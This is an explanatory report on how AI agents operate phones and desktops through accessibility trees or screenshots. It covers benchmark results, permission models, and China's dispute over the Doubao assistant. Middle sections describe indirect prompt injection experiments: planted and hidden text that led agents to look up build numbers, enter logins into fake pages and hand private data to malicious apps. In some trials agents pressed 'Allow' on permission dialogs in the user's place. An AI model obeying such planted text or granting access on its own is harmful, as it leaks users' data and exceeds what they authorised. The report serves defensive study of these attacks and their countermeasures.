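In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test by removing one method at a time from an agent that could write code, use the accessibility tree, or use screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

Two other studies added the tree to screenshots, *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) on a simulated iPhone and *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) with professional engineering software. The table shows some of the results. Scores are percentages of tasks completed or points out of 100, so they are comparable only within a row.

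| Study | Model | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Linux desktop | GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| Jang and colleagues, simulated iPhone | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3 | 51.9 |
| Jang and colleagues, simulated iPhone | GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3 | 15.8 |
| Gao and colleagues, engineering software | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8 | 29.1 |

In one task without the accessibility tree, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the checkout of a food delivery app, then used up its remaining steps trying to switch a small payment control. With the tree, it placed the order and finished the rest of the task in 22 steps. However, the setting with the tree also gave the agent extra commands, such as opening an app directly, so the tree may not explain the whole gain. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did worse with the tree, perhaps because the extra text was hard for it to use.

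In engineering software, the accessibility tree can help an agent find a menu, but the agent still has to choose the right part of a three-dimensional model and the right direction for a cut. This may be why the tree made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. In the same experiment, Kimi K3 performed better with the tree and Gemini 3.7 Flash performed worse.

The studies also disagree about cost. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the agent without screenshots cost $2.45 per task and the agent without the tree cost $2.82. The agent without screenshots also scored slightly higher than the full version, though within normal variation between runs. Gao and colleagues found that agents with the tree took fewer turns but cost 51% to 148% more.

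The difference probably comes from how much data the software sends to the model. Gao and colleagues added an accessibility tree to every screenshot. Wang and colleagues' tool sends a shortened tree, lets the agent request several actions at once, and then reports only what changed. In their comparison, the full version of their tool cost $2.52 per task. CUA Driver, which also uses the tree but by default sends a screenshot with it, cost $5.65, so a badly designed tool can waste the savings that the tree makes possible.

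Screenshots can also cost less than text descriptions of the screen because they can use fewer tokens, the small units of data that a model processes and its provider charges for. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 result in which agents that read text descriptions used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens per step, while an agent that used only images needed 1,196.

Building the accessibility tree can also be slow. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that it took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on the app. Tactile's readings took under a second, so the delay depends heavily on the system and the software. *OSWorld-Human* also compared the number of steps with and without the tree, but used only one task per app, which is too few to judge an app. With the tree, the number of steps fell from 49 to 17 in GIMP, an image editor, but rose from 14 to 50, the maximum allowed,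 in a spreadsheet.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for screenshots. Its agents received only screenshots, because these are available on every system while accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of tasks across desktops, phones and the web, compared with 77.3% for people. On Linux, three leading models beat the human score. On macOS and iOS, the best models were still more than 25 percentage points behind people. Because no run included the tree, the study can't show whether it would have closed that gap, but agents no longer need it to do well on some systems.

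### How each method fails

The accessibility tree fails when developers leave out labels. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined Android screens from a 2024 dataset used to train and test agents. About 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. For input controls such as text fields and switches, the figure was 73%, or 69% if hint text counts as a description. Some of the undescribed images may have been decorative, so the 43% figure could be somewhat too high. These are phone apps, but an unlabelled field causes the same problem on a desktop.

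Tests may also overstate the quality of the accessibility tree. Icons and other tappable graphics without text were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions if people used them in the dataset's recorded tasks. An agent tested on these tasks therefore encounters fewer tappable graphics without descriptions than it would in ordinary use.

Agents that work from screenshots commonly fail by clicking in the wrong place. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that correctly planned to click a blue "Open" button in a code editor, but the model that turned the plan into a screen position kept choosing the wrong spot, and the agent failed after 100 steps. This pattern appeared in 23% of that agent's failures. A named press action would avoid it if the button were in the accessibility tree.

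Agents that use both the accessibility tree and screenshots still fail at many tasks. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people a Windows agent for three weeks. The agent received both inputs and acted through UI Automation. With GPT-5, an older model than those in the OS-Omni test, it completed 52.5% of 1,258 commands. When asked to protect a Word document with a password, it looked for the control under the wrong tab, and having a tree or a screenshot does little to help an agent that doesn't know which menu to open.

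### What the user grants on a desktop

On macOS, the user has to allow each app under "Accessibility" in the privacy settings before it can read and operate other apps. This permission covers other apps generally, so the user can't limit it to the calendar, for example. If someone starts an agent from the Terminal app, macOS usually gives the permission to Terminal, so other programs started there can use it too.

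On macOS, an agent that works from screenshots needs a separate screen recording permission, but it usually needs the Accessibility permission too, because macOS requires it for sending clicks and keystrokes to other apps. Avoiding the accessibility tree therefore doesn't make an agent much less powerful.

Windows has traditionally required no comparable permission. An ordinary program can use UI Automation to read and operate other ordinary programs run by the same user. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes a tree that starts at the desktop and contains the windows of all applications. Windows mainly restricts access by privilege level, so an ordinary program cannot operate one that runs as an administrator. Microsoft makes an exception for assistive technology that declares that it needs this access, carries a trusted digital signature and runs from a protected folder.

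A Windows user therefore gives an agent most of this access by running it. This lets a blind person use a new screen reader without changing any settings, but it also gives malware the same access. Any further limits depend on the agent's developer. Thota's prototype requires confirmation before it sends an email or deletes data, but the prototype itself enforces this rule, and another developer could leave it out.

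### Whether agents are the main users

None of this shows that agents are already the main users of accessibility interfaces. The experiments measure how well agents complete test tasks, not how many people run them. Comparing agents with human users would require counts of people who use screen readers and other assistive technology, apps with accessibility access, and agent sessions that read the accessibility tree.

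Counting apps could give a different answer from counting time in use. Assistive technology may have been a minority of the apps using accessibility interfaces for years, as the 2017 count of popular Android apps by Fratantonio and colleagues suggests. But a blind person may use one screen reader all day, while a password manager needs the accessibility tree for only a few seconds.

Agents could overtake people sooner in how much data they read. The agent in the test by Wang and colleagues took about 29 steps per task, and an agent may read much of a window at each step. One person can also have several agents working at once. On Windows, counting permissions would miss most of this reading, because ordinary programs don't need permission to do it.

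Some users belong to both groups. The blind participants in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues used their screen readers to give the agent commands and follow its progress. The agent and the screen reader both sent requests to the accessibility API for the same disabled person.

The research does show strong interest among developers. Thota wants operating systems to offer a separate interface for agents alongside the one for people, and uses the accessibility tree as an early version of it. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues, 2026) proposes one tree format for Windows, macOS, Android and the web, so that developers don't have to write a separate connection for each. So far, Thota has only planned a full evaluation, and Ramineni and colleagues have not built a working version across these systems.

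### Whether the demand will last

Better vision could reduce the demand for the accessibility tree. *HIDAgent* reports that agents have started to work well from screen pixels, despite the lack of labels. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 could use either method, but it made 94% of its desktop calls through screenshots and the mouse and keyboard. It scored 71.6%, well above GPT-5.4, which made 80% of its calls through the tree. If more models work this way, developers will have less reason to deal with slow or incomplete trees.

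But Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 74.7%, and made 68% of its desktop calls through the accessibility tree. In about 30% of the tasks where GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 used the visual tools, they used them only to look at the screen and acted through the tree. Better vision can therefore replace some reading of the tree without replacing the named actions it provides.

Those actions are also easier to control. Just before pressing an element, the tool from Wang and colleagues checks that it still exists, and if it doesn't, the tool does not press a similarly named one instead. This could prevent an agent from paying the wrong bill when a list changes. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that developers can enforce limits more easily when an agent refers to elements in the tree than when it clicks at coordinates. For example, a developer could require the user's approval before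 the agent presses any button named "Pay".

For companies that run agents many times a day, even a small saving per task could be enough reason to keep using the accessibility tree. When agents make payments, reliability may matter more than cost. I therefore expect many agents to keep using both methods, at least while trees remain incomplete and clicks sometimes miss.

If agents stopped reading the accessibility tree but still needed permission to press buttons, disabled people would lose the benefit of better labels, and users would still have to grant agents the same powerful access.

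## Mobile agents misled by text in the accessibility tree

Much of the text in an accessibility tree comes from people other than the user or the app's developer. In an email app, it includes what senders wrote, and in a calendar, it includes descriptions from other people's invitations.

Suppose a message under the £84 electricity bill tells the reader to open another app and copy something from it. A blind user who hears the message might fall for it, but can ask what it has to do with the bill, and the screen reader won't act on it by itself. An agent's model receives both the message and the user's request as text, and may follow both. Researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone plants text in content that an agent reads and the agent obeys it as if its user had written it.

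### The Radboud University experiment

In August 2026, Deivasigamani and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands published a test of how often this works on Android phones. They used the MobileRun and Mobile-Use frameworks, each with two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

In each trial, the agent received an ordinary request, such as summarising a grocery list, and came across planted text while carrying it out. In eight of the nine places, the researchers planted a request for the phone's build number, which identifies its software version. The number is fairly harmless, but an agent summarising groceries has no reason to look it up in the settings.

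The ninth place was an AppCard, a guide for MobileRun's planning model on how to use a particular app. AppCards don't pass through the accessibility tree. The instructions placed there were for more harmful actions, such as sending private content to someone else.

The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 340 trials with MobileRun and 80 with Mobile-Use. They then read the logs and recorded three outcomes:

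- **Drift:** the agent adopted the planted instruction in its reasoning or plan. Merely quoting or summarising the text did not count.
- **Unauthorised action:** the agent took at least one step towards the planted goal, such as opening the settings.
- **Attack success:** the agent completed the planted goal and revealed the result.

| Framework and model | Drift | Unauthorised action | Attack success |
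|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun with Gemma | 92.2% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| MobileRun with Qwen | 57.8% | 56.1% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use with Gemma | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use with Qwen | 32.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |

Mobile-Use with Qwen started the planted task nearly twice as often as it finished it, so the success rate alone would make the agent look safer than it was. For example, when the planted text was in a calendar event, the agent never reported the build number, but it took a step towards finding it in two of five trials.

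MobileRun's averages include the AppCards, where the attack succeeded every time. Without them, the attack's average success rate falls to 80% with Gemma and about 49% with Qwen.

Mobile-Use still looks safer on these averages, but MobileRun's averages cover four configurations. Compared with the one most like it, which has screenshots and a separate planning step, Mobile-Use was safer with Qwen but not with Gemma. With Qwen, attacks through the phone's interface succeeded in 6 of 40 trials on Mobile-Use and 18 of 40 on that MobileRun configuration. With Gemma, they succeeded in 30 of 40 trials on Mobile-Use and 23 of 40 on MobileRun.

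The next table gives the success rate for each place.

| Place of the planted text | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the browser during a browser task | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Browser overlay during a task in another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Test app, in the tree but not on the screen | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
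| Terms and conditions on a web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Note containing a grocery list | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Notes about a contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| AppCard | 100% | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

With MobileRun, misleading text was usually more effective inside the content the user had asked about than in an overlay from another app. An agent can ignore a pop-up, but it has to read a grocery list to summarise it.

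### Text that does not appear on the screen

In the hidden-text test, an app displayed harmless content and put the planted instruction only in the accessibility tree. The attack succeeded against MobileRun in 19 of 20 trials with Gemma and 13 of 20 with Qwen. Mobile-Use with Qwen completed the attack in two of five trials but took unauthorised steps in four.

A sighted person watching the phone could not have told why the agent suddenly opened the settings. The screen reader uses the same tree as the agent, so a blind person exploring the page would probably have heard the instruction.

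MobileRun usually followed the hidden instruction even when it was also given screenshots, which did not show the instruction. With Gemma, it followed the instruction in nine of ten trials without screenshots and all ten with them. With Qwen, it did so in seven of ten trials without screenshots and six of ten with them.

Across all the places, screenshots had mixed effects. With Gemma and a separate planning step, they reduced the success rate of attacks on MobileRun from 89% to 62%. Without the planning step, they raised it from 85% to 90%. With Qwen, they reduced it from 58% to 51% with the planning step and from 55% to 43% without it.

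Each combination had only five trials, so one trial changes a result by 20 percentage points, and small differences in these figures mean little. Deivasigamani and colleagues wrote the tasks and planted text themselves, and varied the wording slightly between configurations. Pages left open after earlier trials may also have made some attacks easier. An agent might be more likely to resist a request for a bank transfer than a request for a build number. The experiment shows that these agents are easy to mislead, but it doesn't measure how often attackers would succeed against real users.

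### Agents that rely on screenshots

An agent that ignores the accessibility tree can't read text that exists only there, but it can still read planted text in an email or on a web page. Screenshots can also contain things that people don't notice.

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (July 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried seven attacks on five frameworks that rely mainly or entirely on screenshots. They assumed that the user had already installed a malicious app. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks.

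One attack displayed text too faint for people to notice. Six models read it in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. The text was a neutral phrase with no instruction, so the test did not measure whether agents would obey hidden instructions. Agents could also read text in the corners of a screenshot, which the phone's rounded display cuts off.

In a separate demonstration, planted text did change how one of the agents, AppAgent, behaved. The malicious app used this to run a command on the computer controlling the agent, so the harm spread beyond the phone. In another test, all five agents entered login details into a fake WeChat page in every trial, as people had done with fake Facebook forms in the Cloak and Dagger study.

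Asking the user to confirm risky actions gives limited protection. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent typically asks only when its model classifies an action as sensitive, and planted text can make the action look routine. They recommend basing the decision whether to ask on the action itself, so that a payment would always require confirmation regardless of the text on the screen.

More recent evidence suggests that closed models have similar weaknesses. *Who Asked for My Data?* (Wu, Peng et al., 2026) tested nine agents, including MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with five models. A malicious app withheld something the user wanted, such as the status of a refund, until the agent supplied private data from another app. The attack worked in 94.4% of 14,650 trials. The rate was 98.2% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 81.8% with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of the five.

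In these attacks, the app presented its demand as an ordinary step in the task, so it needed no hidden text. Android's consent system worked as designed, but in some trials the agent pressed "Allow" in the phone's permission window in place of the user. The app could then read the user's contacts without the agent's help, and the permission could remain after the task ended.

Wu and colleagues also tried hiding the private data from agents. On Android, the attack still succeeded every time when they restricted only the accessibility tree. Restricting screenshots cut the success rate to 44%, and restricting both did not lower it further. A bank that removed account details from the tree might gain little protection against agents, while preventing blind customers from reading those details with a screen reader. Android's accessibilityDataSensitive property keeps the details available to screen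 readers that carry Google's label, but agents could still read them from an unprotected screenshot.

### Filtering out hidden text

Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest comparing the accessibility tree with the screenshot and flagging text that appears only in the tree. They have not tested this defence. It would have flagged the instruction in their test app, but it would also flag a lot of text that developers write for blind people.

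The most common example is the description of a picture, which a screen reader speaks but which may not appear on the screen. Buttons and links have hidden text too. Stanford University's *screen reader only content* gives the example of a shop button that sighted customers see as "Add to Cart", while a screen reader announces which drink it adds. WordPress's *The CSS class screen-reader-text* explains how to add an article's subject to a "Read more" link without changing how the link looks.

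WebAIM's *Invisible Content Just for Screen Reader Users* advises developers to use hidden text rarely, because blind and sighted people should usually get the same content. It warns that long instructions meant only for screen readers usually do more harm than good. A filter could treat a hidden paragraph of instructions as more suspicious than a three-word hidden label. But length is only a clue, because a blind person may need a long description to understand a chart.

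The way a page hides text also does little to distinguish attacks from labels meant for screen readers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of planted instructions on the web, counts text as invisible if, for example, the page clips it or shrinks it to almost nothing. WordPress's method for hiding screen reader text does both, so a filter that used only this visibility test would mistake labels for attacks. The study avoided this error because it applied the test only to text it had already identified as a planted instruction.

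Search engines have faced a similar conflict, because some websites hide keywords to improve their ranking. Google bans hidden text meant to manipulate its search engine, but allows hidden text meant to help screen reader users. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the author's purpose. Google can have a person review a doubtful website, while an agent has to judge that purpose before its next tap.

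A mistake by the filter could cause the kind of error it is meant to prevent. In a list of bills, for example, every button might be marked "Pay", with hidden labels naming the suppliers. If the filter removed those labels, an agent would have to work out from the layout which button belongs to the electricity bill, and it might pay the wrong one.

Where the filtering takes place also matters. If Android or a browser deleted hidden text from the accessibility tree, blind people would lose the labels their screen readers rely on. If the agent's software filtered only its own copy, screen readers would be unaffected, but a blind person who relies on an agent would still be worse off if the agent could no longer name the buttons. A better approach would be to keep the hidden text, mark it as invisible, and let the agent use it to identify a control but not to change the task.

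Developers may respond to careless filtering by leaving labels out. If agents rejected pages with a lot of hidden text, a shop could lose sales because it had described its products properly for blind customers.

### Tracking where text came from

Another defence is to record who wrote each piece of text. The agent can then take its task only from the user and treat text from web pages as information.

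*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, an agent that works this way, and tests it on copies of GitLab and Reddit. The software gave the agent each page's accessibility tree but replaced posts and other user-written text with placeholders, leaving the sites' own buttons and labels readable. Planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of trials, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model.

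The tasks suited this method because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, and it could do either without reading the withheld text. When a task depends on withheld text, Prudentia can ask the user to approve the text as trustworthy. It can also read the text without approval, but it then needs permission for each later action that has real consequences.

Prudentia could work well with assistive technology. The accessibility tree keeps its hidden labels, and a blind person can have an email read out without approving anything first. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. That would save a lot of effort for someone who uses a switch control and needs several presses to reach each button. But approving the whole email also approves any instruction planted in it, so the approval screen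 has to make the full text easy to check by ear.

Prudentia treats whatever the website provides as trusted, so this kind of tracking would not stop an attack in which an app's own developer planted the text, as in the Radboud hidden-text test. On Android, it would also need information that the accessibility tree does not now provide, because a node identifies the app it belongs to but not whether the developer, a friend or a stranger wrote the words. If developers supplied that information, screen readers could use it too, for example to warn that what looks like a bank notice came from another customer.

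### Permissions for a single task

A misled agent can do less damage if it lacks the permissions to carry out the planted instruction. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSentry, which turns each request into a short list of allowed actions, blocks everything else, and withdraws the permissions when the task ends.

In the AgentSentry demonstration, a user asked an agent to register for an app, which involved reading a code from an email. The email also contained an instruction to forward private messages. Without AgentSentry, the agent followed that instruction. With AgentSentry, it could read the code but not send email, so it finished the registration without leaking anything. The demonstration covered a single scenario on a simulated phone, so it shows that the idea can work but not how reliable it is.

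Similar checks did less well in a larger test. Wu and colleagues adapted two other published defences for phones. One checked whether each action fitted the user's task and reduced the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 73.5%, while the other restricted where data could go and reduced it to 65.8%. The rate was lower still, at 50.1%, when the user instead told the agent not to take personal data from other apps or grant extra permissions. But users would have to know about the danger and remember to mention it.

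Limits like these would make a screen reader unusable, because it has to run continuously instead of finishing a task. The operating system would have to apply them to agents and exempt screen readers, but Google's isAccessibilityTool label covers both screen readers and agents designed for disabled people. If Google exempted every app with the label, disabled people using those agents would get less protection from planted text than other users, even though they depend on agents most.

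Disabled people may also make requests that are hard to turn into a short list of permissions. A blind person might reasonably ask, "Tell me what's on this screen and help me deal with it," but the software can't determine in advance which permissions that requires. AgentSentry builds its lists from templates, so it might grant too few permissions for an unusual request or have to ask the user an extra question.

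### An operating system built around the user's intent

Android's Computer Control confines an agent to a virtual display but still has it operate ordinary apps. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical change, a system called Aura in which agents would not use the screen at all. A central agent would interpret the request and pass each part to an agent belonging to the relevant app, and a protected part of the operating system would check every message between them.

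Planted text would still reach an agent under Aura, because a calendar agent has to return descriptions that other people wrote. Aura marks this text as untrusted and keeps the mark on anything the agent derives from it. The user has to approve any sensitive action, such as a payment, that uses the marked information.

The researchers compared Aura with two versions of a commercial phone assistant, Doubao. Aura carried out the harmful request in 4.4% of 45 risky tasks, while the two versions of Doubao did so in 42.2% and 40.0%. But only ten of the tasks involved indirect prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten, so Aura's improvement came from other risks, such as offensive content and private information. Aura also ran on a simulated phone with made-up app functions and used a different model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Aura's design protects against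 planted text.

Aura's main benefit for screen reader users is that it would leave the accessibility tree to assistive technology, so nobody would need to remove hidden labels from the tree to protect agents. Its drawback, which declared functions already have, is that developers would no longer need to label their buttons for agents.

Aura requires "physical user approval" before untrusted information reaches a sensitive action. As with Protected Confirmation, this could exclude people who use voice or switch controls, unless Aura accepted a press from their software while rejecting one from a misled agent. Every agent would also need an identity issued through a registry that operating system and phone makers help run. This would make impostors easier to block, but a small developer of assistive technology would need the registry's approval before disabled people could use its agent.

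## The Doubao phone and China's dispute over agent permissions

Doubao, the phone assistant used for comparison in the Aura research, is at the centre of a Chinese dispute over who must agree before an agent operates an app. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, develops the assistant. Earlier Chinese assistants relied on Android's accessibility permission, but ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE gave Doubao a more powerful system permission. The companies behind many of China's largest apps objected.

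### Assistants built on the accessibility permission

By early 2025, several Chinese phone makers offered assistants that could order lunch or send a WeChat message after a spoken request. *便捷背后存在信息泄露风险,手机智能助手应该怎么用?*, published in Legal Daily that March, explains that many of them worked from screenshots and pressed buttons through the accessibility permission, without asking the app's developer. The newspaper's reporter found that some assistants asked users to turn on the permission, some had it on by default, and some offered no way to turn it off.

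Phone makers can turn on the permission themselves because they build the version of Android that their phones run.

Yang Zijiang, a lawyer quoted in the article, called the permission a back door and said that, apart from disabled people, its main users had been trojans and cheating tools. Yang wanted assistants to get consent from both the user and the app, an idea now known in China as dual authorisation. Yang also objected that assistants depend on other companies' apps while drawing users away from the advertising that pays for those apps.

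The security researcher Liu Huiyong says some agents turn on accessibility permissions without the user's knowledge (Wang, 2025, *手机越“懂”你,隐私越透明?*). *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a study of six phones by a Chinese think tank, the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, which found that the phones' assistants did this without notifying users. Some assistants turned the permission off after each task, while others turned it on to order a car and left it on.

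### Two standards that disagree about consent

The China Software Industry Association published two standards on these questions in 2025, six months apart. The first, *移动互联网服务可访问性安全要求* (2025), or T/SIA 050, covers the security of accessibility in mobile services. The second, *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), or T/SIA 065, covers the behaviour of agents. They set opposite rules on whether an app has to consent.

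| Subject | T/SIA 050, April 2025 | T/SIA 065, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility services | Only for disabled people and others who need special assistance, and never on by default | Not mentioned |
| Consent | The app's first, then the user's | The user's. Apps should not demand further authorisation |
| Payments | No specific rule | Agents should not make them |
| Disabled users | Logins that work with a screen reader, less abrupt time limits, and security alerts by sound or vibration | Notices and requests for consent in a form that suits them |

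T/SIA 050 also forbids operating systems from using their privileges to read or operate an app without the app's prior authorization. Phone makers therefore could not comply by replacing the accessibility permission with a stronger one.

Google's rule on accessibility services depends on whom the developer designed the app for, whereas T/SIA 050's depends on whom the permission serves. Under T/SIA 050, a general assistant could apparently use the accessibility service to pay an electricity bill for someone with a motor impairment, but not for someone who just dislikes tapping. The electricity company would have to agree first, though, and T/SIA 050 makes no exception to this requirement for disabled customers.

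T/SIA 065 removes the company's veto but also prohibits agents from paying. An agent could find the bill and open the payment page, but the woman would have to press "Pay" herself. The same rule covers transfers, electronic signatures and giving consent on the user's behalf, so an agent that followed it would not press "Allow" in a permission window. Some agents did press it in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The rule is a sensible precaution against misled agents but, like Protected Confirmation, it disadvantages people who have difficulty pressing buttons.

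The association does not explain why it changed its position on consent. The preface to T/SIA 065 mentions balancing the interests of the whole industry. Three names appear in both lists of drafters, so the change did not come from an entirely new group.

Both documents are what China calls group standards, which industry bodies issue and companies can choose to follow. Neither standard by itself obliges a phone maker or an app developer to do anything, and each side in the dispute can cite the one it prefers. However, a contract can make a group standard binding, and a court might consult one as evidence of good practice.

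### The first Doubao phone

ByteDance and ZTE launched the Nubia M153 on 1 December 2025 at 3,499 yuan (about US$495), for developers and people in the industry. Its assistant could compare prices, place orders and reply to messages across several apps in response to one spoken request.

*WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reports that within days, WeChat was logging out people who used the assistant to run it, citing an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told customers to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and that its existing security controls might have reacted. According to Sacks, Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked the phone.

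ByteDance's team replied that the assistant used its system permission only with the user's explicit consent, and did not make payments or complete identity checks for the user. The team also said that it did not store screen contents in the cloud or train models on them. But a widely shared video showed a user's bank balance appearing on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. The video does not prove that the statement was false, because ByteDance could have deleted every screenshot and still kept the balance in another form, such as an answer in a synchronised conversation. A promise about screenshots might therefore not reassure a bank, since a customer's balance could still appear on other devices.

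ByteDance then described the phone as a technology preview and stopped the assistant from operating apps whose owners had objected. Huxiu's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), a critical opinion column, puts the number of preview phones at 30,000.

### How INJECT_EVENTS differs from the accessibility permission

The permission at issue is INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program inject input, such as taps, into any app. Android reserves it for software digitally signed by the phone maker, so ByteDance could use it only because ZTE built the assistant into the system.

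Many press accounts say that INJECT_EVENTS also lets the assistant read the screen. A developer's blog post, Jishuzhan's *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, attributes screen reading to a second permission, CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT. The blog is a modest source, but its account matches Android's design, which separates the power to inject taps from the power to capture images. The second permission covers windows that apps hide from ordinary screenshots, including screenshots taken by an accessibility service.

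| | Accessibility service | INJECT_EVENTS |
|---|---|---|
| Who can hold it | Any developer, once the user enables the service | The phone maker and partners whose software it builds into the system |
| What it allows | Reading the accessibility tree, pressing named buttons and making gestures | Injecting taps, swipes and keystrokes, but not reading the screen |
| What the user sees | Normally Android's warning and a switch in the settings | No standard warning or switch, only what the assistant's developer chooses to show |
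| What an app can detect | Which services are enabled | Possibly the phone or the assistant, but not reliably which taps came from a person |

Sacks writes that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's, but WeChat and the banks still reacted to the phone, so their apps must have recognised something about the device or its software. This kind of defence is crude. In September 2026, owners of the second Doubao phone reported that the game Honor of Kings had logged them out, although ByteDance said its assistant had not touched the game. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but if the game was reacting to the phone itself, it locked owners out even when they tapped the screen themselves.

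Android's accessibilityDataSensitive property would not help these apps, because it limits accessibility services and the Doubao assistant doesn't need one. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, was surprised that ZTE had granted such access without app developers' consent.

The move from the accessibility API to the INJECT_EVENTS permission has mixed effects for disabled people. Blocking accessibility services does not keep the Doubao assistant out of an app, so apps are less likely to block screen readers in the attempt. But developers of independent screen readers or switch controls cannot obtain INJECT_EVENTS without a deal with a phone maker. If agents move to system permissions while companies restrict the accessibility API, small developers of assistive technology would be left with the weaker form of access.

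### A court order and government guidelines

China's first court order against an agent concerned the older method. On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an injunction in an unfair competition case. MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026) reports that the injunction required the developer to stop developing and operating the agent immediately.

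TMTPost's *智能体第一案，判了什么*, a June 2026 commentary, describes the agent as open-source software that used the accessibility service to tap, swipe and type for its users. The court also ordered the developer to stop offering downloads and to delete tutorials and data. It did not accept the argument that the software should be left alone because it was open source and not for profit.

The commentary concludes that an agent needs the platform's consent as well as the user's. This goes further than the order, because an injunction of this kind protects one side while the case continues and does not settle the law. The commentary also relies on a similar American injunction, which Amazon had won against the AI company Perplexity. Ning (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, reports that an appeals court has since cancelled it. The court considered the user to be the one visiting Amazon, and Perplexity's agent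 to be the user's tool. Chinese courts don't have to follow this reasoning, but the Chinese and American decisions no longer agree.

Another Chinese case may be relevant. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, lists a hearing at the Hangzhou Intermediate Court about an AI agent alleged to have diverted another company's users ("traffic hijacking").

The government has so far avoided saying directly whether an agent needs the app's permission as well as the user's. In May 2026 three agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines meant to both regulate and encourage agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). *News & announcements* (2026) from Aiegis, a company that makes tools for checking agents' authority, quotes a requirement that agents "must not exceed the scope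 of user authorization". That wording protects the user but doesn't address the app's consent.

Later that month the national standards authorities published eight guidance documents on connecting agents to one another (Han Kun Law Offices, *新法规目录*, 2026). Such guidance is not mandatory either.

### The second phone and consent by silence

The second Doubao phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, received network access approval on 1 September 2026, according to TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026). It went on sale to the public on 16 September. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) notes that ByteDance offered the phone's ability to operate other apps only as a beta, although this had been the preview phone's main attraction.

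The assistant still uses INJECT_EVENTS, but app developers can now use the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) to tell ByteDance what the assistant may do in their apps. A developer can refuse altogether or set different rules for particular pages and actions, for example by forbidding screenshots. For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only system apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance began extending it to any app whose developer had not refused.

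Huxiu's columnist compares this to a neighbour who says he will walk in unless you lock the door within a month. The column also points out that ByteDance's own cloud business, Volcano Engine, helped write a recent standard for agents in finance, which forbids them to read or operate a financial app's screen without the institution's authorisation.

SAEP falls between the two software industry standards. ByteDance accepts an app's refusal, which T/SIA 065 would not require, but it doesn't wait for the app's permission, as T/SIA 050 would require. One practical argument for this is that thousands of small developers may never answer a request, and an assistant that had to wait for all of them would be of little use. But these developers may also never have heard of SAEP, so their silence is weak evidence of what they want.

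The large companies did answer. Caixin's *“豆包手机”再碰壁 微信、淘宝等超150款APP拒绝智能体操作* (2026) reports that on 14 October ByteDance published a list of more than 150 apps whose developers had refused to let the phone's agent operate them, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay. Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counts 151, including 65 from Tencent, which owns WeChat, 23 from Alibaba and its affiliates, 14 from the video company Kuaishou and 11 from the delivery company Meituan. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

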